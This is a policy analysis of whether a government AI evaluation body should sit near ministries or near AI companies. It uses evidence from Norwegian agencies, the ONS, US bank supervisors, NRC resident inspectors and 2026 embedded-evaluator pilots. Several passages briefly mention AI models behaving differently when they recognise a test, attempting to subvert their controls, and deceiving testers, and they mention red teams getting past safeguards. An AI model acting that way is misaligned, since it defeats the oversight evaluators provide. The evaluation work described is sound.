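Norway is a good place to study the effects of distance because it moved several regulators out of Oslo in the mid-2000s and left its ministries there. In *Agencification and Location*, Egeberg and Trondal (2010) used a large survey of agency officials to compare agencies in the capital with agencies elsewhere. They found that location made little difference to agencies' autonomy from their ministries, their influence, or how well they coordinated with other institutions.

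The survey dated from 2006, when some of the agencies had only just moved. Their staff may still have had friends in the ministries, and the effects of distance could have appeared later as those people left. Kühn therefore repeated the test with a survey from 2016. It went to a third of the professional staff with at least a year in post in every Norwegian agency, and about 60% replied. Kühn kept the 1,031 respondents whose work involved European Union rules, many of which Norway applies without being a member. They came from 44 agencies, 17 of them with headquarters outside Oslo.

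The survey asked officials how much influence their parent ministry had on the way the agency applied EU law. Of those who answered, 82% said "much" or "very much". Kühn then compared officials in Oslo with those elsewhere, controlling for factors such as rank, education and how politically contentious their field was. Oslo officials rated ministry influence 0.16 points higher on a five-point scale, a gap small enough that it could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from Kühn's figures puts the true gap between 0.4 points more ministry influence in Oslo and 0.1 points less. The survey therefore rules out a very large effect but not a modest one.

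Other factors mattered more than distance. Ministries had more influence when they had their own unit working on the agency's subject, when agency staff sat on ministry working groups, and when the subject was contentious. Officials outside Oslo joined those working groups about as often as officials in the city. All the factors together explained only 9% of the differences between officials' answers.

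Kühn also interviewed 11 officials at two agencies, and the agency farther from the ministries had the closer relationship with its own ministry. The communications regulator is outside Oslo, but Kühn rated ministry influence as high for three of its four interviewees and medium for the other. At the medicines agency, in Oslo, the rating was low for six of the seven. The communications regulator's ministry had staff covering the same subjects, so officials called each other directly. One described explaining new policy problems to the ministry and recommending a response, which is the kind of influence an AI evaluator wants. Staff at the medicines agency mostly left contact with the ministry to their managers. Two agencies are too few to prove much, but at least one has advised its ministry from another city.

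Jacobsen and Trondal (2023), in *Institutional geography*, used the surveys from both years and again found only a weak link between distance and autonomy. Autonomy depended much more on how contentious an agency's work was. They concluded that moving an agency away from its ministry is an ineffective way to make it more independent.

### Would the result hold for an AI evaluator?

The Norwegian studies are the strongest evidence that an agency's location matters little, but they apply only partly to an AI evaluation body. Kühn and Jacobsen and Trondal measured how much control ministries had over agencies, while an evaluation body needs to influence ministries. A ministry can control a distant agency through annual instructions and still ignore its advice. Only Egeberg and Trondal looked at the agencies' own influence, and they relied on agency officials' accounts. Those officials may overrate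 their agency's influence, and those who have never worked in the capital may not know which conversations they are missing. Asking ministers whose advice had changed their minds would be a better test.

Norway is also a small country, with about five and a half million people, so its senior officials can get to know one another more easily than those in Washington can. Its ministries also had practical reasons to stay in touch with their agencies. A competition authority's decisions bind companies, so its ministry has to know about them wherever the authority is located, whereas nobody is required to read a report from UK AISI.

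Kühn suggests that distance may do more harm to an agency's ties with industry or other parts of government than to its tie with its parent ministry. The ministry tie is usually the strongest, so an agency that moves will work hardest to keep it. This matters for an AI evaluator because many departments could use its findings. UK AISI answers to the Cabinet Office, but a test showing that a chatbot can help make anthrax also concerns the officials responsible for health, defence and policing.

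In a 1989 Norwegian study, summarised by Kühn, Jacobsen found that ministries had more contact, coordinated better and had more influence on each other after moving closer together. One ministry can't give another orders, so it has to persuade. An AI evaluator is in the same position with every department except its own, so for those departments Jacobsen's study is probably a better guide than the surveys of agencies and their parent ministries.

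### The ONS and its users in London

Charles Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, drew a similar lesson from the ONS's years in Newport in his 2016 review. He wanted the office to increase its presence in London to strengthen its links with the Treasury, the Bank and private users, according to *ONS “needs to increase London presence” a decade after south Wales move* (Dunton, 2016). He told MPs that the ONS needed to deal with users across the country and "cannot just sit down in Newport" (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016). Many of the main users were in London, although the Treasury has since opened a second site in Darlington, in north-east England.

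Bean's most specific concern was staff exchanges. Bank of England economists might be willing to spend a year or two at the ONS, but less willing to move their families to Newport. A London base would let them work mainly in the capital and make occasional trips to Wales. Through the exchanges, the ONS would learn how the Bank used its figures, and the Bank would learn how the ONS produced them. Bean did not want to move the main operation back to London, because staff who had learned the work in Newport would leave rather than pay London house prices.

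The evidence that distance caused the problem is mixed. With the ONS in Newport, large users such as the Bank and the Treasury told Bean that it could be slow but was very helpful, while smaller users found it hard to get any information from it. This fits Kühn's suggestion that weaker ties suffer first, but Bean thought that limited resources could also explain it. He did not compare the ONS's contacts before and after the move, so his recommendation rests on users' complaints and his own judgement. He had also used the ONS's work himself as a senior official at the Bank.

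Government departments were meanwhile hiring their own experts. Dunton reports that the number of economists and statisticians in the civil service rose from 595 to 1,535 over 20 years, while the number of statisticians at the ONS rose only from 172 to 210. Ministers with analysts in their own departments have less need to consult the ONS in Newport. The move can't explain the whole trend, since about half of those years came before it. But the trend shows how an expert agency can lose its special position without doing anything wrong, because policymakers find other advisers.

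### CAISSI and the White House

Something similar happened to America's AI evaluation body in 2026, although it had not left the capital. NIST already listed the body's Washington office in December 2025.

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 drew senior officials into AI testing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among the first to weigh in on the government's response. Around the same time, Lutnick, whose department contains CAISI, invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, to manage the centre jointly with him, Reuters reported, citing the technology news site The Information.

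In early June President Trump signed an executive order that invited companies to give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before a wider release. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up classified tests, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. CISA had lost a third of its staff, so it probably wasn't chosen for its spare capacity.

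On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work the centre was already doing. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre tests, had called for a stronger centre a week earlier.

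The pause drew objections in Congress. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office praised the centre for showing publicly how the capabilities of leading Chinese models compared with those of American ones. The pause may not have covered all such work, since the centre also assessed GLM-5.2, which came out that same month. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that in July the centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director. By August members of Congress were asking why the public reports had stopped.

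On 12 October Reuters, again citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. That month Trump also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI "czar", responsible for coordinating AI work across the government.

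In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story cited two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The centre had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent director. The White House did not answer specific questions about it.

### Sites and reporting lines

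CAISI's experience suggests that its reporting line mattered more than its location. The Commerce Department's headquarters is a few minutes' walk from the White House, so distance had little to do with the coordination problems. Several layers of management separated the centre from the President, with its director reporting to the head of NIST, who reported to the leaders of the Commerce Department. Other departments were also competing for the same work. The June order shifted influence to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA by assigning them a task, without relocating any staff.

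The reported plan would change both where the three officials work and whom they answer to, so its results won't show which change mattered. The White House evidently thought a new reporting line alone was not enough, since it could have left them where they were. It could consider moving them partly because the centre already had a Washington office. If the three work there, they can change employers without moving house. A government that wanted to do the same with a body based entirely in Kansas City would have to persuade its leaders to relocate, and such moves have a poor record.

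The episode suggests only that an office in the capital was not enough to protect CAISSI's role. It does not show how a centre outside Washington would have fared. Such a centre might have done worse, with no one on hand to object when the order was being drafted.

### Influence and independence

Critics of the new arrangement told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise CAISSI's work and that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make such decisions. Others argued that working closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is far below what its full list of tasks might cost.

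Both predictions could come true, because the White House might fund the centre generously but publish little of what it finds. The order to pause the public reports supports the critics' fears about Cairncross, who helped give it and would supervise the three officials. But the order came four months before the reported plan to move them. Being inside the Commerce Department had not protected the centre's right to publish, so leaving the officials there would not have restored it.

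Norway's government hoped that putting regulators outside Oslo would protect them from politicians, but the surveys suggest it made little difference. Legal and organisational separation does seem to matter. *Political Leadership and Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Egeberg and Trondal, 2009) found that agency officials paid significantly less attention to politicians' signals than ministry officials did, after allowing for task, rank and how contentious the subject was. Politicians also watched contentious subjects more closely wherever the officials worked. AI was about as contentious as any subject in Washington in 2026, so a US evaluator should have expected political interference wherever it was located.

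Law could do more than distance to protect an AI evaluator's findings. Transformer points out that Congress has never written CAISSI's current responsibilities into law, which makes it easier for a president to reassign them. Congress could require the centre to publish its test results within, say, 90 days, with exceptions for classified material, and could bar a president from dismissing its director without cause. Those rules would work equally well in Washington, San Francisco or Kansas City. Evaluators could still brief policymakers privately as soon as they had a result, before publication was due.

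A duty to publish might, however, reduce the centre's access to models. Companies submit unreleased models voluntarily, and some would hesitate if the centre had to publish embarrassing results. The centre could reduce this risk by agreeing with companies in advance how much detail to publish about unfixed weaknesses. If companies still refused, Congress would have to choose between making testing compulsory and letting the centre publish less in return for more access.

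## Do evaluators need to be near the companies they examine?

Evaluators can test a finished AI model from another continent, so most of what UK AISI and CAISI do today doesn't require an office near the companies. Distance matters more when evaluators want to know how a company trains and monitors its models. Much of that information is in employees' heads, or on computers that the company won't open to people elsewhere. Studies found that American banks took more risks after their supervisors' local office closed. Supervisors can also grow too friendly with the firms they watch, which economists call regulatory capture, but there is less evidence on how often being nearby causes it.

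### Which work distance hinders

An evaluator can test a model from anywhere, given a connection to it and an agreement about what to try. UK AISI's red team, based in London, got past ChatGPT's safeguards this way. Testers can also work this way before a model is finished. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors both early and near-launch versions of its o3 model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning.

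Evaluators can review documents and interview staff from a distance, but it is harder. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. A company can supply all of that by file transfer and video call. But outsiders can ask only for documents they know about, and they mostly meet the people the company puts forward. Someone with a desk in the building is more likely to hear about a cancelled test or an argument over a launch date.

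Evaluators can examine some material only on the company's premises. OpenAI requires its embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside the company, to use a secure on-site environment. They cannot do this work remotely, but only because of the company's security rules. A government could try to negotiate access to the material in a secure room in its own building, or pass a law requiring companies to allow this.

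How much evaluators lose by working outside a company depends on what they are looking for. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a model just before release is not enough. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the first two points are hard to dispute, because a tester who sees only the finished model can't find out how the company used or monitored it earlier.

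### Bank supervisors who moved farther away

American bank regulators have opened and closed many local offices while the rules stayed the same for every bank, so researchers can measure the effect of distance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) sets policy in Washington for banks with a national charter and leaves daily supervision to more than 60 field offices. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, studied what banks did after their field office closed. They took the offices' addresses from 30 years of the OCC's internal telephone directories, according to their summary in CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017).

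The researchers compared banks affected by the OCC's office closures with other banks in the same metropolitan area at the same time. This comparison would be misleading if the OCC had closed offices because their banks were in trouble, but it mostly closed a small office when a larger one nearby was losing business, and merged the two.

After a closure, the affected banks' core capital, the money that absorbs losses, fell by 3.7% relative to assets compared with the other banks. A bank whose capital equalled 8% of its assets would drop to about 7.7%. Capital fell because the banks paid more of it to shareholders, not because they lost it. They increased dividends by 10% more than other banks did, and they failed more often two to three years later.

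Gopalan and colleagues checked this result in several ways. State-chartered banks in the same areas, which the OCC doesn't supervise, did not change their behaviour. Banks became more cautious when the OCC opened an office nearby. The effect was no weaker late in the period than early on, so better communications technology had not made up for the distance. The evidence on driving time is weaker. In the 2017 version, banks that ended up a longer drive from their supervisors generally cut their capital more, but under the strictest comparison this held for only one of two size groups.

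*The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, 2024) found much the same in office closures by all three federal bank regulators between 2002 and 2013. It compared banks whose regulator's local office had closed with banks in the same county that had a different regulator and whose office had stayed open. The affected banks increased their lending by 6 to 10%, mostly in riskier loans such as those for commercial property. Their overall risk rose by 19 to 32% of the sample average, and by more where the new office was farther away. They also set aside less money for bad loans, and set it aside later. Banks that had lost their local office before the 2008 crisis were more likely to fail during it. The two studies agree on the direction of the effect, but they are not fully independent because they share some OCC closures.

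This effect would probably be weaker for an AI evaluator. Lim and colleagues studied small community banks, whose examiners travel to them from an office. Much of what matters about such a bank, like the owner's character or the state of the local property market, never appears in its accounts. AI companies keep much more of their work in writing and in code. Bank supervisors could also act on what they learned by making a bank hold more capital. Moving UK AISI next door to a company would help it find things out but would not give it the power to order changes.

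Moving closer can weaken supervision if it drives out the staff. In 1983 a regional regulator of savings and loan associations, which mostly made home loans, moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, saying that Dallas's airport would make it easier to visit the associations. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that 37 of the 48 people in the regulator's supervision division quit, leaving two field agents to oversee almost 500 associations across five states. The associations moved about 7 percentage points more of their assets into risky property, and more of them failed. According to an earlier version of the paper, the extra risk-taking stopped after two years, when examiners arrived from other parts of the country.

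Shortly before that move, the supervisor's president warned that its staff had skills "not routinely available in any job market". An AI evaluator that moved to San Francisco to be near the companies could have the same problem, gaining better access to them but losing almost all the staff who could use it.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further than the bank regulators and posts inspectors permanently at nuclear plants. It started doing this in 1978, after a trial showed that the practice made better use of inspectors' time. The NRC now keeps two inspectors at each operating plant. They live nearby, check the operator's work in person and respond when something goes wrong.

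Congress worried early on that inspectors who saw the same plant staff every day would lose their objectivity. The NRC responded partly by limiting how long an inspector could stay at one plant. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997), a paper for the agency's commissioners, covers this history, and the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025) covers the latest change.

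| Period | Longest stay at one plant | Main reason for the limit or change |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | To keep inspectors objective |
| From 1981 | 5 years | Trouble recruiting and keeping inspectors |
| Phased in from 1998 | 7 years | To save money on moving staff |
| From 2025 | 10 years | Trouble filling posts |

The limit more than tripled through extensions, each made mainly because of money or staffing. None rested on new evidence that inspectors stay objective for longer. Callan, then the NRC's senior manager, wrote that the five-year limit appeared to have helped, but gave no measurement to support this.

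Compulsory moves were expensive for the inspectors too. In 1983 the NRC estimated that the average inspector lost about $7,700 by relocating, and GAO argued that there were better ways to protect objectivity than moving people on a schedule. In fiscal 1997, 39 inspectors left the programme, 22% of the total and twice the rate of three years earlier. Inspectors below the senior grade had been at their current plant for an average of only 1.4 years. Their full stays would have been longer, but probably few reached the five-year limit. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) still blamed the later seven-year rule for making the posts hard to fill. The NRC now plans to let inspectors telework full-time for up to three years at the end of a tour, so that they needn't move immediately.

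The NRC combines rotation with other safeguards. Under its manual *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, resident inspectors spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. Their managers watch them at work at least once a year where practicable, talk to them several times a week and assess their objectivity in the annual review. The manual treats antagonism towards a plant as a failure of objectivity, just like favouritism. Managers also ask the plant's operator for feedback, which is risky because operators have the most reason to complain about a strict inspector.

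These safeguards need people and money. According to the NRC, in 2025 a government shutdown contributed to the agency missing its target for giving resident inspectors experience elsewhere, and staffing at seven resident offices fell below 90%. The agency now also plans smaller and less frequent visits by teams from its regional offices. That saves on travel, but fewer outsiders will see what a resident inspector might have missed or excused.

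### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and cited bank supervision as a precedent. Anthropic announced the first arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company gave six METR staff laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams, and encouraged employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures, according to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian-language report on the deal (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

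A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. An outsider could have estimated the pace from public benchmark scores, but would have found it much harder to judge how much AI contributed.

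But readers can't check most of the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories in its October announcement. Perhaps these older terms applied because the work began in August. METR was allowed to say whether its conclusions depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

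OpenAI followed in November with tighter terms. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Each works on an agreed subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its access.

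Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but made the same criticism. Remote access on better terms may therefore be more useful than a desk in the building. An evaluator in London with a company's internal documents could learn more about it than one in San Francisco who can look at only one set of tests.

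### Does closeness make overseers lenient?

The bank studies suggest that any harm from capture was smaller, on average, than the benefit of being nearby, because banks became riskier when their supervisors moved away. Some capture may still have occurred. Gopalan and colleagues found that banks with a longer relationship with their field office reacted less when it closed. Perhaps supervisors had already gone easy on the banks they had known longest, so those banks had less to gain when the supervisors left, though there are other possible explanations.

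Lim and colleagues also describe research by Agarwal and others on American banks that federal and state supervisors take turns examining. The state supervisors were more lenient under identical rules, apparently because they worried more about the local economy. Officials who live among the people who depend on a firm can be reluctant to punish it. The OCC admitted in 2013 that examiners who stay at one bank for years can become too familiar with its managers. Neither finding shows how large these effects would be for examiners who work inside a company full-time.

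AI evaluators have social ties to the companies wherever they work, because the field is small. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants. Moving a government evaluator out of San Francisco would do little about friendships its staff made before joining. Rules on disclosing relationships and on who may examine which company would probably do more.

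So far METR has been willing to contradict its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. One disagreement after eleven weeks is encouraging, but capture is thought to develop over years.

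Companies can also hire the evaluators away. They offer far higher pay, and they can easily assess an evaluator who has worked in their offices for months. There is little evidence yet on how often this happens. At the NRC, the share of resident inspectors leaving the agency altogether rose from 2.3% in fiscal 1994 to 9.7% in fiscal 1997, but Callan's paper doesn't give the number who went to work for plant operators. OpenAI's terms include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A public body could likewise bar its staff from joining a company for, say, a year after examining it. A ban covering the whole industry would be a mistake, because many of the body's best applicants expect to return to the industry after a short stint in government.

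### What a public body could copy

A government AI evaluation body could copy the most useful parts of METR's deal: a company with no veto, a short list of grounds for redaction agreed in advance, and the right to say when redactions hide something important. Unlike METR, it would answer to a government that could stop it from publishing, so it would need a similar promise from that government too. The White House, not an AI company, told CAISI to pause its public reports.

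The work doesn't take many people. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. A body that examined five companies that way twice a year would need about six full-time staff, out of the forty or so that CAISSI can afford. But METR mostly looked at one question, so a fuller examination would take more. Its results would also have to be comparable between companies. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

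Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. UK AISI and CAISI also depend on companies' consent, so staff they embedded under today's arrangements could lose their authority in the same way. The NRC can post inspectors at a plant because its power to inspect doesn't depend on the operator's consent. A legislature could give an AI evaluator the same right of entry, though companies might then volunteer less than they do now.

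Rotation would be easier for AI evaluators than for nuclear inspectors, who usually have to move house when they change plants. An evaluator who switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would only change commutes. The companies would probably object that the evaluator was carrying secrets to a competitor. A few months of remote testing between postings might reassure them, because details of a training run lose value quickly.

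### Companies in several cities

No single site is near every company whose models need testing. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, Google DeepMind is in London, and Moonshot AI and Z.ai are in China. Chinese companies are unlikely to let American or British officials work in their offices. Evaluators can test these companies' open-weight models from anywhere, but they can't see how the companies trained the models.

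Britain and the United States could each examine the companies based in their own country and share what they learned. The companies would have to agree, and the British examiners of Google DeepMind might find that some of the decisions they cared about were made at Google in California.

UK AISI could also send its own people. If three of them spent eleven weeks in San Francisco, at £250 a night each for lodging and £1,000 each for flights, the trip would cost about £60,000, less than 0.1% of the institute's annual budget. Finding three specialists willing to spend that long away from home, and a company willing to let them in, would be much harder than funding the trip.

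## Does splitting an agency between two cities work?

A government that expects to send evaluators to the same city several times a year may decide to open an office there instead. Several agencies have ended up with two sites, mostly because they left the capital, lost too many specialists, and kept or rebuilt an office there. The British Treasury instead chose to open a second office, in Darlington, and staffed it mainly by hiring in the region. These offices have let the agencies keep or hire people they would otherwise have gone without. Nobody has shown that they improved the agencies' work, and the costs of running two sites are only partly known.

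### Keeping an office in the old city

In mid-2018 the APVMA decided to keep 30 to 40 specialist scientists and decision-makers in Canberra. It still planned to have about 150 staff in Armidale a year later, according to The Northern Daily Leader. Six scientists had moved to Armidale by that November, far fewer than the Canberra office kept.

The concession didn't cover everyone, and 42 staff took voluntary redundancy on 1 July 2019, The Canberra Times reported. By November the agency had 51 people in Canberra and 120 in Armidale. Its travel spending rose from just under A$200,000 a year before the move began to A$480,000 in 2017–18 and A$625,000 in 2018–19, an increase of about A$2,500 per staff member over the level before the move. Some of the increase probably came from the move itself, such as managers flying in to set up the new office, so a settled agency with two sites might spend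 less.

The agency also set aside A$1.355 million for space in Canberra that it no longer filled but was renting until October 2020. That is more than the extra travel costs in three years. A body that opens a small second office and keeps its headquarters full would avoid this cost.

Matthews's 2023 evaluation recommended a gradual return to Canberra, but Murray Watt, the agriculture minister, left the regulator in Armidale to spare it another upheaval. He also dropped the requirement that all its staff work there, according to HR Career's *APVMA to stay in place*. Barnaby Joyce, who had ordered the original move, called this a "back door shutdown" and complained that the agency was filling its executive posts in Canberra. Joyce was defending his own project, but he had a point about the executive posts, because ambitious staff in one city have a reason to leave if the senior jobs are concentrated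 in the other.

The ONS followed Bean's advice and went back to London solely to be closer to its users, keeping its headquarters and core units in Newport and Hampshire. Brecknell (2016), in *Office for National Statistics will have increased London presence "within a year"*, reported that two managers were already working in London to build links with economists and data specialists. The ONS could not yet describe what else it would have there.

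Three US agencies ended up split between two cities after a new president reversed his predecessor's decision to move them. When the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) moved its headquarters back to Washington, the Interior Department kept Grand Junction as a western headquarters. The Economic Research Service and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture also kept their Kansas City offices. BLM never set measures for judging its move, so we can learn little from its experience about whether two sites work.

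### Hiring in Darlington

The Treasury had never permanently based policy staff outside London until it opened its Darlington office in 2021. It shares the Darlington Economic Campus with eight other departments and public bodies, including the ONS. The Department for Education already had about 700 staff in the town. The other organisations had added about 600 by mid-2023 and 1,000 by autumn 2024, according to *Celebrating 2024*, an article by two civil servants who work on the campus (Dudman and Gracey, 2024).

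Urban, Pope and Thomas (2023) wrote the main independent study, *Settling in*, for the Institute for Government, a London think tank. They visited the campus in November 2022 and interviewed officials there and in London, as well as local politicians and businesses. They judged the campus a success so far, despite some early scepticism. Many interviewees had a stake in that success, so the study is better evidence of how the campus worked than of whether it was worth having.

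Departments recruited about 80% of the staff in the north of England, and the rest moved from London. Of the Treasury's officials in Darlington, 69% were new to the civil service. The town alone could not have supplied them, since it ranked 257th of 331 local authorities for residents with degrees or similar qualifications. But it is on a main railway line and next to a motorway, and officials didn't have to be in the office every day, so people could commute from as far as Leeds.

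Civil service pay also compared better with local earnings there. The median salary for the grades just below the senior civil service would put someone among the top 10% of earners in the North East, but outside the top 20% in inner London. The pay was still too low for some candidates. One interviewee had encouraged a local business's financial controller to apply to the Treasury. The controller was prepared to take a 50% pay cut, but the Treasury offered even less.

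The campus hired many capable people from the local council, the police and crime commissioner's office and the health service, and some of these bodies then ran short of skills. Urban and colleagues thought the campus would have to send experienced people back to these employers to be sustainable.

An AI evaluator couldn't count on doing as well in a similar town as the Treasury did. The Treasury wanted able generalists, and most regions have some who can't or won't move to London, but most don't have AI specialists in that position.

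### Promotion away from headquarters

The Treasury and the Department for Business and Trade allowed staff to do any job from Darlington, so nobody had to go to London to be promoted. The Treasury also sent senior people early. In 2023, 14 of its roughly 130 staff there were deputy directors or above, including Beth Russell, one of its second permanent secretaries. The other organisations on the campus had 21 people at that level between them, with about nine times as many staff.

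Some useful jobs could not move. A minister's private secretary, who helps run the minister's office, learns how decisions are made and often rises quickly afterwards. Alex Thomas, who co-wrote *Settling in*, told MPs that Darlington had only one such post, or possibly two, Civil Service World reported. Junior staff there did get unusually close contact with senior officials, but that advantage will shrink if the campus adds many junior recruits and no more senior people.

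Staff in Darlington did tend to stay. Annual turnover there was 5.5% in 2023, against 8.8% across the civil service, according to the UK government's *Places for Growth Formative Evaluation Report* (2024), which assessed the whole programme of moving posts out of London. The new office can explain only part of this, because the rate there was already lower in 2021, when the campus had barely started, and the figure includes people in long-established offices. Interviewees told Urban and colleagues that people in the region like to stay in a job longer, which would suit work that takes years to learn.

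### Getting ministers to meet by video

Rishi Sunak, who founded the Darlington campus as chancellor, had a Treasury minister visit every week. Officials told Urban and colleagues that they cared more about being able to join ministers' meetings by video than about these visits. Officials couldn't do senior policy jobs from Darlington if the department replaced them at meetings because they weren't in London. The foreign aid department's office in East Kilbride, which Thatcher's ministers had insisted on, was short of senior staff because the department kept calling them down to London.

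The arrangement depends on the habits of whoever is in charge. Thomas called it "fragile" and said that a chancellor who insisted on meeting in person would quickly drain the energy from the campus. The campus has so far survived a change of government. Rachel Reeves, the Labour chancellor, chaired a ministerial board on economic growth there in December 2024, and builders are working on a permanent office for more than 1,600 staff, due in 2028, according to Tees Valley Combined Authority's *Mayor Hails Rapid Progress As New Darlington Economic Campus Base Takes Shape* (2026).

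Darlington officials contribute to the Budget and lead on subjects such as energy and pensions, according to the Treasury's own account in Civil Service World's *Treasury claims ‘significant progress’ on Darlington hub*. It is harder to establish whether the advice is any different. In an interview, Urban and colleagues heard that officials in Darlington knew more about small firms' debts than their London colleagues, who thought first of big conglomerates, but they accepted that the campus's effect on policy was very hard to isolate.

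The 2024 evaluation for the government, based on a survey of 825 civil servants and interviews with 50, was similarly cautious. It rated the evidence that the wider programme had improved policymaking as weak and the result as inconclusive. It also found that the programme had not cut routine travel to London or brought ministers and top officials out of the capital more often. Senior staff in the regions still had to go to London to be near ministers.

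The Treasury commissioned its own study, *Interim evaluation of the Darlington Economic Campus* (2024). Tees Valley Combined Authority's *Economic Campus Report Reveals Huge Jobs Boost in Darlington and Wider Region* (2025) reports that 78% of people surveyed for the study agreed that the campus had increased job opportunities. That is good news for the town but little evidence about the Treasury's work. A value-for-money evaluation will follow a year after staff occupy the new building, so probably not before 2029.

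### What two sites cost

Travel is the easiest cost of a second office to measure, and savings can offset it if the office is in a cheaper city. The government's evaluators found that rent and running costs were about £3,170 a year per person lower in the buildings used for relocated posts than in London. If a trip to Whitehall costs £300 in fares and lost time, as in the earlier illustration of Hardman's method, eleven trips a year would use up that saving. Lower salaries outside London would pay for more trips, though fewer for an AI evaluation body.

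The extra management is harder to see. A second site needs people to run it and to handle its building, security and hiring. In the British programme, many of the officials who coordinated regional offices volunteered to do so on top of their normal jobs, because their departments hadn't provided enough staff. The time they spent wouldn't appear in the accounts as a cost. A department of thousands can easily absorb this work, but in a body of 40 people, one site manager and one administrator would take up 5% of the staff.

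Small offices also have few openings for promotion. Suppose an office of ten has two senior posts and people hold them for five years on average. One post would open every two and a half years, and an outsider might fill it. A headquarters with ten such posts would have two openings a year. Darlington avoided this problem by putting nine organisations in one place and letting people apply for London jobs without moving. The available evidence on promotion there comes from interviews and counts of senior posts. Comparing the promotion rates of Darlington and London staff of the same grade would be a better test.

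Poor communication between the two sites is the least-measured drawback of a split. One Darlington team found it hard to sketch ideas together over video. A trainee who travelled to London once a month to meet others on the same scheme still felt like a stranger among them. In the wider programme, some staff worked in offices with nobody else from their team and felt isolated. Urban and colleagues also feared that officials far from Parliament would misjudge the mood there, and that the two sites might become rivals.

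These are complaints and predictions, so they show that the problem exists but not how much damage it does. The damage is probably greater in work that changes quickly. A tester who finds a new way past a model's safeguards may mention it over lunch weeks before writing it up, and colleagues in another city would not hear about it until then.

### The San Francisco offices of UK AISI and CAISSI

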